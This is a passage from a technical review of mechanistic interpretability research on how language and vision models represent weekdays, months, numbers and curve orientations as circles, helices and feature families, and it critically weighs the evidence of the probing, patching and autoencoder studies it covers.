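where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point in the plane back into five components. (The paper prints x̄ where PWx̄ must be meant, because only a point in the plane can be subtracted from another.) Friday, for example, is number 4, so its point is (−0.90, −0.43).

The formula also replaces everything outside the plane with its average value. Engels and colleagues did this because other parts of the activation might also encode that the day is Monday, and later layers could use them as a backup.

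They compared this with three baselines: copying all five principal components from a prompt with the new day or month, copying the whole layer, and replacing the whole layer with its average. Pairing every prompt with every alternative day or month gave 294 tests for weekdays and 1,584 for months. The score was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative score means the new answer had the higher logit.

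In the early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole layer in both models and on both tasks, with the strongest evidence for weekdays. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17 because the attention heads had by then copied the day to the final token. Engels and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that the circle is causal.

Changing the circle also usually worked better than copying all five components, even though those components contain the circle. The five-component baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged, including backups, while the circular intervention averaged it out. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, so it can't show that the circle carries more of the relevant information than the five components do.

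For each prompt, the intervention keeps or sets only two of the 4,096 dimensions in Mistral's activations and replaces the rest with their average over the 49 prompts. No real prompt would produce the resulting activation. The average still contains whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the text is a calendar sum. So the circle is enough for the model to determine which day to use within this template, but the test doesn't show that the model needs the circle, or that the circle would be enough in other kinds of text.

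The probe might also have found a usable "circle" even if the model had not arranged the days in calendar order. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, and a linear map can send them to the corners of a heptagon in any order. The probe uses five components, which gives it much of this freedom.

Engels and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by fitting the circular probe inside a plane that the autoencoder search had found at layer 8 of Mistral without using the calendar prompts. A linear map of a plane can rotate, stretch or flip a ring of points, but it can't reorder them. The average score at layer 8 was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe, so restricting the probe to this plane made the score only slightly worse.

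When Engels and colleagues used the two layer-8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary probe stopped working, with a score of 0.029, while the probe from the autoencoder's plane scored −2.32. They suggest that the autoencoder may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. Its probe probably transferred better because the autoencoder learned from general text, whereas the ordinary probe could rely on details of 49 prompts at a single layer. I find this result the most convincing evidence that the circle is more than a product of the probe.

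They also tested points away from where the days normally lie. At layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the point over a grid of 21 radii, from zero to twice the normal radius, and 100 angles, and mapped which day got the highest logit at each position. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. But because the map shows only the top day at each position, it would have sharp-edged sectors even if the logits changed smoothly with the angle. Seven separate detectors, each for one direction, would also divide the plane into sectors.

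### Where the addition happens

If the model represents the day as an angle, it could add by rotating that angle. Engels and colleagues found some support for this at the final token of Mistral's weekday prompts. PCA showed no obvious circle there, so they used regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the offset alone. At layer 25, the remainder formed a very clear circle, ordered by the answer. The subtraction leaves such a circle intact because the seven offsets from any starting day lead to all seven answers, whose points average to zero. They suggested that the model might compute the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do.

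Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They first located where the model does the addition. For each layer, they trained a subspace of at most eight dimensions so that copying the activations in it from one month prompt to another would change the starting month. At the final token, this worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18 and much less often just after it, where the answer could first be copied. The two inputs therefore combine in that MLP. Circular probes recovered the circle of inputs at the month token throughout the model, but they could not reliably find a circle of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition.

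Patching then showed what layer 18 had computed. Copying the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a month prompt tended to make the model answer February, about as often as it answers such month questions correctly without intervention. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt gave 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with an extra hundred, over 60 percent of the patches from months gave the predicted number, and none gave a month.

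The strongest evidence against rotation comes from sums that lead to the same month. On a twelve-month circle, 3 and 15 are the same point because both mean March. But patching from prompts with these sums gave different numbers, so the model had not yet discarded the extra year. When the model got a month wrong, as with twenty months after October, patching still recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63 percent of cases, which shows that the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

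The errors fit this account. Feucht and colleagues report that the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68 percent when it was between 13 and 24, and 31 percent when it was above 24. Simple rotation around a circle would not make December harder to cross than June. Mistral's mistakes in the earlier experiment are weaker evidence for the same account. It got 13 of the 78 prompts that cross the new year wrong, and 6 of the 66 that do not.

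The addition in layer 18 does use circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-ten numbers, rather than 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary addition and used them to change the sums in calendar prompts. For example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. The answers changed to the intended targets only when the researchers made the inserted values ten times as large as the natural ones, which suggests that other parts of the activation also carry the sum.

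These findings weaken the claim that the circle is the unit of computation for the whole task, but they don't contradict the interventions at the day token, which changed the day that went into the sum. Llama-3.1-8B seems to use the circle to identify the input, and a circle appears again for the output, but the addition happens elsewhere. Without addition by rotation, this task no longer supports the argument that the plane can't be split, because twelve separate directions are enough to recognise August and convert it to 8. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral, and they caution that the mechanism may not generalise to other models. They also studied only forward addition, so we don't know how the model answers questions such as how many months lie between July and September.

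### Between the days

The circles from the autoencoder search consist mostly of separate clumps, one for each day or month. To test whether points between the clumps could represent intermediate times, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane found from the weekday names alone. The "very early" phrases lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" phrases closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

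This shows that a phrase can move a day along the circle in the expected direction. But the experiment had no control phrases and no intervention on the position, so it doesn't show that the model uses that position to represent the time.

Gupta and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that combined a clock time with a weekday. They found the same kind of shift, but it was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 percent) lay outside the weekday plane.

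In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day up to halfway along the circle towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large step off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model represents the time of day, but it doesn't seem to do so by position between two weekdays.

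A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly the sentence favoured each day. As the sentence became less certain, the activation at the final full stop moved inwards along the direction of one of the two days, rather than around the circle towards the other. When the two days were equally likely, the points were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Distance from the centre therefore behaves somewhat like confidence, which fits the idea that a vector's length encodes the strength of a feature. For neighbouring days, the two directions were too close together to separate the groups cleanly.

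A steering experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven possible answers, at layer 28 of the same model. When they moved an activation along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, but when they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days. This happens because the straight line passes near the centre, where no day stands out. If the days formed a regular heptagon, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 of a radius from the centre.

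The average distance between the output probabilities and those the model produces naturally was 0.34 along the weekday curve and 0.93 along straight lines. The figures for months were similar (0.36 and 1.09). This is good evidence that following the curve is a better way to move between days than following a straight line. But layer 28 is close to the output of a 32-layer model, so a smooth change there may largely be a smooth change in the logits.

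Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts but moved the day token at layer 2, which left the model many more layers to process the change. The output now stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. In a separate set of ordinary sentences, a small step along the circle had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day in Llama, 6.7 times as much in Mistral, and 1.3 times as much in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

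The pattern is much weaker when the step can go in any direction. The effect between days is then 12 percent larger in Llama, 30 percent in Mistral, and 1 percent in GPT-2 XL. Some of the pattern also comes from the logits of the weekday names themselves, although it did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names. They also note that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate where natural activations lie.

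In the web text, excerpts ending in the same weekday were originally scattered widely, with a typical spread of 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. The seven clean clusters appeared only after the researchers swapped in each of the other six days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which cut the spread to 0.23. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together without rotating them much. This supports seven separate states, but the position of a single activation in the plane depends on that text as well as the day.

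Weekdays are perhaps the least likely place to find a continuous feature, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave quantities such as colour to future work. They also did not test two intermediate points in Mistral: "weekend", which lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", which lies between December and January. These points suggest that at least some positions between neighbouring days or months have their own meaning, though they don't make the circles continuous.

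## Circles and helices for numbers

The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 that Llama-3.1-8B uses for calendar sums come from how it represents numbers in general. Researchers first found such circles in much smaller networks trained only on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 4 = 2, because dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

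### The clock and the pizza

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied why some networks begin to solve new examples long after memorising the training examples, a delay known as grokking. They concluded that the later success comes from structured representations, which for modular addition formed a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer uses the circles to add modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 13.

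The method, now known as the clock algorithm, places each number n at the point (cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number. Two school formulas turn the points for a and b into the point for their sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

On an ordinary clock, with p = 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 4 is at (−0.5, 0.87). For their sum, the first formula gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 after rounding. This point is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because 14 and 2 are the same point.

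To choose an answer, the network compares this point with the point for every candidate c by taking their dot product, cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer. But with a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the answers on either side score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. A circle with k = 40 puts neighbouring numbers 127 degrees apart, so the neighbouring answers score −0.61. Networks therefore add up the scores from several circles. Nanda and colleagues removed either these few frequencies or all the others at different stages of training, and found that the circular method had been improving steadily before test performance suddenly jumped.

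The formulas require the network to multiply, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a modulus of 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but the networks with constant attention seemed to use a different method, which the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

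The pizza algorithm averages the two points. On the clock, 11 + 3 and 5 + 9 both make 2, and their midpoints are (0.43, 0.25) and (−0.43, −0.25). Both lie on the line through the centre at 30 degrees, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that make 2. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, using absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. It therefore can't solve 10 + 4, although the clock algorithm can.

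With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be far from opposite on another. The network with constant attention got 32.8 percent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 percent when they kept three. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in this network's logits, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula.

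Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped all the neurons that belong to one representation, compared hundreds of trained circuits, and concluded that both architectures use the same algorithm, with equivalent manifolds. Both sides of the dispute find circles in the embeddings, so the circles alone can't show whether there are one or two algorithms.

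### Waves in ordinary addition

A circle is a natural way to represent numbers in modular addition, where they wrap around, but not in ordinary addition, where 99 + 1 is 100 and not 0. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) still found periodic structure in ordinary addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7 percent of new sums right.

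They then looked at how each layer changed the logits of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favoured numbers with the right last digit. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, showed strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as much longer ones. The long waves give the approximate size of the answer, and the short ones distinguish it from its neighbours.

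To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the layers' outputs and measured the accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors matched the two roles. Removing the long waves from the MLPs' output left the last digit right but the answer off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from attention's output caused errors smaller than 6.

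The waves come from pretraining on text. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same sums did not develop them. It reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reached 54 percent when trained from scratch, but 100 percent when it started with frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model.

These filters remove waves from what the layers contribute to the answer, so they don't show how the model stores the numbers it is adding. The evidence for larger models is weaker still. Zhou and colleagues report that all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made were multiples of 10 and suggest that these models use the same features. But a model that added digit by digit would also be off by a multiple of 10 whenever it got only the tens digit wrong.

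### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the stored numbers themselves. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 percent. They modelled the activation at a number's token as

h(n) = C · (n, cos 2πn/T₁, sin 2πn/T₁, cos 2πn/T₂, sin 2πn/T₂, …)

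with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression after reducing the activations to 100 principal components. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line. With four, it describes a line plus four circles, which they call a generalised helix. The number 23, for example, is at 108 degrees on the period-10 circle, together with 3 and 93, and at 83 degrees on the period-100 circle, between 22 and 24. Since sin πn is zero for every whole number, the period-2 "circle" is really just a coordinate for odd or even, which leaves eight coordinates.

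To test the fit, they ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for the correct number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. The PCA column uses as many principal components as the helix has terms.

| Task | Whole layer | Helix | Circles without the line | PCA | Polynomial |
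|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of copying the whole layer. PCA does better on three of the other tasks, so the activations must contain useful information that the helix omits. The line adds little to the circles on any task, partly because n and the sine of period 100 have a correlation of −0.78 over the range 0 to 99, so the period-100 circle can capture most of the linear variation in n.

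The controls for the helix are stronger than those for the weekday circle, where the probe could fit the days in almost any order. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers beat PCA on the remaining 20 percent. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

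They also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that builds the new helix, but they suspect it uses the angle-addition formulas, as in the clock algorithm.

The helix for a + b also fitted less well in Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 neurons in the model's layer 18 that matter for addition, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. Each of the 28 responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the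 same period.

On calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that responds to the starting day, month or hour and another that responds to the offset, and they multiply the two. The angle-addition formulas need such products. In ordinary addition, however, both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers, so it is still a guess that the model uses the formulas there.

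When GPT-J got an addition problem wrong, its answer was off by exactly 10 in 74 percent of cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the final readout step, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and so also favour the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one. Forgotten carries seem not to explain the answers that were 10 too small, since these were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

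### Does the helix split into parts?

Whether this helix is separable or a mixture depends on which coordinates we include. Suppose that every number from 0 to 99 is equally common, and take only the coordinate for odd or even and the period-5 circle. Each combination of a remainder modulo 2 and a remainder modulo 5 occurs ten times, so the mutual information between the two remainders is 0 bits, and these three coordinates separate into two features.

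Adding the period-10 circle makes the coordinates dependent, because the last digit of n determines its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5. The period-100 circle determines n, and therefore every other coordinate. It shares 1 bit of information with the odd-or-even coordinate and log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, with the period-5 circle.

No rotation can remove this dependence. Suppose a rotation split the coordinates into independent parts a and b. Each point on the period-100 circle would then be a sum u + v, where u depends only on a, v depends only on b, and every u occurs with every v. If u took two different values, every v would have to lie on two different circles of the same size. These cross at no more than two points, so v could take at most two values. By the same reasoning, if v varied, u could take at most two values. If both varied, there would therefore be at most four points, but the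 circle has 100. If only one varied, say v, then b would determine n and therefore a, so the parts would not be independent.

The full helix is therefore not separable, but still reducible because it is a mixture. All the even numbers have the same odd-or-even coordinate, so half the points lie in one hyperplane and the mixture index is at least 0.5. Small amounts of noise don't change this. Without that coordinate, this argument for reducibility no longer applies.

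Separability also depends on how often each number occurs. Text contains many round numbers, so suppose that multiples of ten are ten times as common as other numbers. An even number is then more likely than an odd one to be divisible by 5, and the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5 have 0.16 bits of mutual information. The three coordinates that were separable before are, strictly, no longer separable, although the score is still low.

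This dependence comes from the data, as it does for the latitude and longitude of real places, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the coordinates together. Interventions are more informative. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons for different periods write in perpendicular directions. When they switched off only the two neurons for odd and even, Llama shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. So the model computes the periods separately at that layer, even though the period-100 circle determines all the others.

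### Peaks, probes and later models

The finding that models represent numbers with waves has held up in more models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) probed six models from three families, using numbers in ordinary sentences instead of isolated sums, and found that wave-like representations clearly dominated.

But a periodic pattern in the embeddings does not guarantee that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same web text. A transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, both developed strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The researchers also trained linear probes to read off a number's last digit. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the transformer's probe scored 85, while the LSTM's stayed at chance.

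The two results are compatible because a peak only requires numbers with different last digits to have different average positions. If the individual numbers are scattered widely enough around those averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text has the same peaks. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training text with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, the peaks remained, but probes on the transformer fell to chance accuracy. The evidence that models use Fourier features to add therefore comes from the filtering and patching experiments, not from the peaks.

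The same study suggests that the periods come from the way we write numbers. Models trained on six-digit addition in base 15 had readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that size and parity lie along linear directions. This is consistent with the helix, which also has a line for size and a single coordinate for odd or even. Findings on carrying conflict more clearly. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) links errors to how close a sum is to a boundary where a carry would change, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such pattern in GPT-J's errors of −10. *The Shape of Addition* relies on probes and two-dimensional plots, and it does not locate the neurons or layers that do the carrying.

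The most direct evidence that the helix is limited comes from Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that handles images as well as text. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) trained subspaces in the model's late layers so that swapping their contents between prompts would change the number it wrote. Intervening only on directions aligned with Fourier waves recovered 23 percent of the causal effect. This figure is not directly comparable with the 86 percent for GPT-J, because the GPT-J experiment measured a rise in one logit and patched the number being added. Kantamneni and Tegmark had also warned that models that split numbers into separate digits, as Gemma-2-9B does, must need additional steps to add them. Still, the result suggests that a helix fitted to one- and two-digit numbers in older models may not capture most of what a newer model uses.

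## Curve detectors in image networks

Researchers worked out how an image network represents the orientation of curves several years before the first papers on circular representations of weekdays, and much of the vocabulary for feature manifolds comes from that work. Orientation is continuous, so an experimenter can test any value by drawing a curve at that angle. It is harder to test whether a language model uses the positions between weekdays or whole numbers, because these are discrete.

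The network is InceptionV1, a 2014 model trained to sort photographs into categories. It applies the same neurons at every position in an image. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) described ten neurons that respond to curves in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron has a preferred orientation. The researchers plotted each neuron's response against the angle of the curve, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve, and found a roughly Gaussian bump around the preferred angle. As the curve rotated and one neuron stopped responding, another started.

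A neuron's weighted sum fell to about zero when the curve was 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, and was most negative for curves beyond that. Each neuron therefore covers about 90 degrees. If the ten were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and a typical curve would activate two or three of them. Cammarata and colleagues called the group a family because its members detect the same shape at different orientations. InceptionV1 has other such families. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the same kind of tuning curve to neurons that respond where a finely patterned area meets a smoother one.

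In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect meaningful properties, so Cammarata and colleagues tested the curve neurons in several ways. One was feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. This always produced curves, even when the procedure rewarded differences between images. If a neuron had responded about equally to curves and to something unrelated, images of the unrelated thing should have appeared too.

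But an image made to excite a neuron may reveal little about how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. Many of the photographs that most excited neuron 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers traced the response back through the inputs from the previous layer and found that the curves had caused it.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 responded to them. The labels matched the strong responses well, but most responses are weak, and many of the images that caused weak responses had no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted images by response strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total. They attribute the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that the labelling missed. Some of these images did contain faint curves, but 45 percent is a lot to explain this way, so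 the evidence that the neuron has no second function is weaker than the evidence that it detects curves.

Drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. The smooth bump is only an approximation, because barely visible changes in the angle or curvature of a drawing sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations.

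In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how it assembles curves from lines and edges. As a last test, they wrote their own network using the same ideas. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original network's do, across a range of radii and orientations, so the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the tuning curves.

### The missing orientations

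The ten neurons' tuning curves are unevenly spaced around the circle of orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. If two neighbouring neurons are more than 90 degrees apart, a curve halfway between them is more than 45 degrees from both and activates neither. Cammarata and colleagues noted that "double curve detectors", which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill the gaps. But a double detector's response alone doesn't show which of its two orientations is present.

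Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected that the missing detectors were in superposition, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of mixed3b where the curve neurons are concentrated. The dictionary had eight times as many elements as neurons. Gorton then tested the elements on drawn curves, as in the original study. Some closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered.

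One double curve detector broke down mainly into one element for each of its two orientations and a third that still responded to both. Gorton thought the third might be an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active elements. As the penalty increased, the maximum response of the element for both orientations fell, and those of the single-orientation elements rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it is one example, and Gorton presents the whole study as an early report of examples rather than a systematic survey.

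The family of curve detectors may have still more members. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the element most concentrated in the part studied first had only about 80 percent of its weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated elements, but an autoencoder trained on one part of the layer can miss features that are spread across several parts.

That study measured which orientations each element responds to, but not how the elements are arranged in activation space. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, citing one of Gorton's own posts on X. The paper itself studies rotation with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. This variant takes the activation for one image and predicts the activations for 16 rotations of the image and their mirror images. Each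 dictionary element therefore consists of 32 vectors, one per version of the image, and comparing them shows how the representation changes as the image rotates.

The vectors for a curve element match again only after a full turn, while those for a line element match after half a turn, because a line looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees. A closed loop is expected, since a full rotation has to lead back to the starting point. But the loop for curves doesn't close early, so the representation distinguishes a curve that bulges upwards from one that bulges downwards.

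### Finding an angle from two responses

Two neighbouring detectors can locate an orientation that neither of them prefers. Suppose that one prefers 0 degrees and the other 36 degrees, and that both have Gaussian tuning curves with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The response is then down to 8 percent of its peak at 45 degrees, roughly as in InceptionV1. A curve at angle θ with strength a produces the responses

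r₁ = a·exp(−θ²/800) and r₂ = a·exp(−(θ − 36)²/800)

For a curve at 12 degrees with strength 1, r₁ is 0.84 and r₂ is 0.49. The first response alone is ambiguous, because a curve at −12 degrees would also give 0.84, and so would a fainter curve at 0 degrees. Dividing r₁ by r₂ cancels the strength, and taking the logarithm gives

θ = 18 − 11.1·ln(r₁/r₂)

The logarithm of 0.84/0.49 is 0.54, so θ = 18 − 6 = 12 degrees. A 10 percent error in one response would change the estimate by only about one degree. If the curve doubles in strength, both responses double and the estimate stays the same. The pair (r₁, r₂) therefore moves outwards along a ray as the strength increases and changes direction as the curve turns, as Olah's conditions for a linear representation require.

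Real tuning curves are less regular than this, so an estimate from them would be rougher. The calculation also shows only that the angle can be recovered from the responses, not that later layers use it.

### A list of detectors or one circle

InceptionV1's curve detectors can be interpreted as separate features with overlapping ranges of orientation, or as samples from a circle of orientations that together represent a single continuous quantity. The calculation above works equally well under either interpretation.

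Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic explains why the choice is difficult. Any multi-dimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional features, since each point on the manifold has its own ray. But a continuous manifold has infinitely many rays, and if no set of them is more natural than the others, it makes more sense to treat the manifold as one feature. Olah suggested looking for continuity between the known values and for a privileged set of one-dimensional features.

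Continuous activations are weak evidence that curve detectors form a single circular feature. Turning an image slightly changes its pixels slightly, and the network's computation is continuous, so activations between the preferred orientations would exist even if the network had only separate detectors. A better test would be to move an activation a small step around the circle and measure the effect on later layers. Gupta and colleagues did this for weekdays in Llama and found larger effects between the days than at them. For curve detectors, equally large effects at every orientation would favour a single circle, while peaks between the preferred orientations would favour separate detectors.

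The number of detectors could also help show whether the network has a fixed list of orientations or represents orientation continuously. With a fixed list, larger dictionaries should eventually stop finding detectors with new preferred orientations, whereas if orientation is continuous, a larger dictionary can keep adding elements between the existing ones, for example by going from ten elements 36 degrees apart to twenty 18 degrees apart. Gorton's curve results support continuity only weakly, because they show that the neurons were an incomplete list but don't show how the number of orientations changes over a range of dictionary sizes.

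Counting curve elements could also be misleading. Gorton found that a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into one element for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same orientation. If curve elements similarly split by texture or radius, there would be more of them but no additional orientations.

One could test whether some orientations are privileged by training several autoencoders from different random starting points. If their elements always settled on the same angles, those angles would be good candidates for separate features, but if the angles shifted freely between autoencoders, they would look like arbitrary samples from a continuous circle. Stable angles wouldn't be conclusive, because photographs may contain more curves at some orientations than at others, which could lead the elements to the same angles even on a continuous circle.

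### One block for all orientations

The most direct support for the circle comes from *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun at the interpretability company Goodfire. Their method replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions, and limits how many blocks can be active at once. When they showed InceptionV1 curves at different angles, a single block followed the rotation continuously. They conclude that both the neurons and the autoencoder elements give a fragmented view of one continuous space.

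Different parts of the block changed at different rates as the curve turned. The first harmonic peaked once per turn, and the second peaked twice, at 0 and 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

It might also explain a weaker effect from the 2020 study. In the two layers before mixed3b, curve neurons responded mainly to one orientation and slightly to the opposite one, which Cammarata and colleagues called an echo. A neuron that combines the harmonics as 0.5·cos θ + cos 2θ would behave this way, responding with 1.5 at 0 degrees, −1 at 90 and 0.5 at 180.

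However, the harmonics don't rule out a list of detectors, because ten separate neurons with identically shaped, evenly spaced tuning curves would also produce them. With the Gaussian curves from the calculation above, and all orientations equally common, the first two principal components of the ten responses form a circle and explain 43 percent of the variance. The next two explain 30 percent and form a circle that the responses go around twice. The block method is also designed to find subspaces, so finding the family in one subspace is partly a result of the method.

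A better argument for the circle is that it may be a simpler description. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the paper behind the Goodfire post, blocks describe the activations of vision models more compactly than single directions do. If one block and an angle can replace many overlapping detectors with little loss of accuracy, that is a good reason to prefer the circle for explaining the network, though it doesn't prove that later layers treat orientation as a single variable.

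### From images to text

The comparison with language models is useful but limited. In text, researchers usually can't vary a quantity freely, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" change the meaning in other ways too. They also usually don't know in advance what shape to expect, whereas for rotation they do.

The number of characters in a line is a more promising quantity, because researchers can vary it by wrapping the same text at many different widths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a family of features for this count in a language model. They compared these features to curve detectors because each responds to its own range of counts and neighbouring ranges overlap.

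## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

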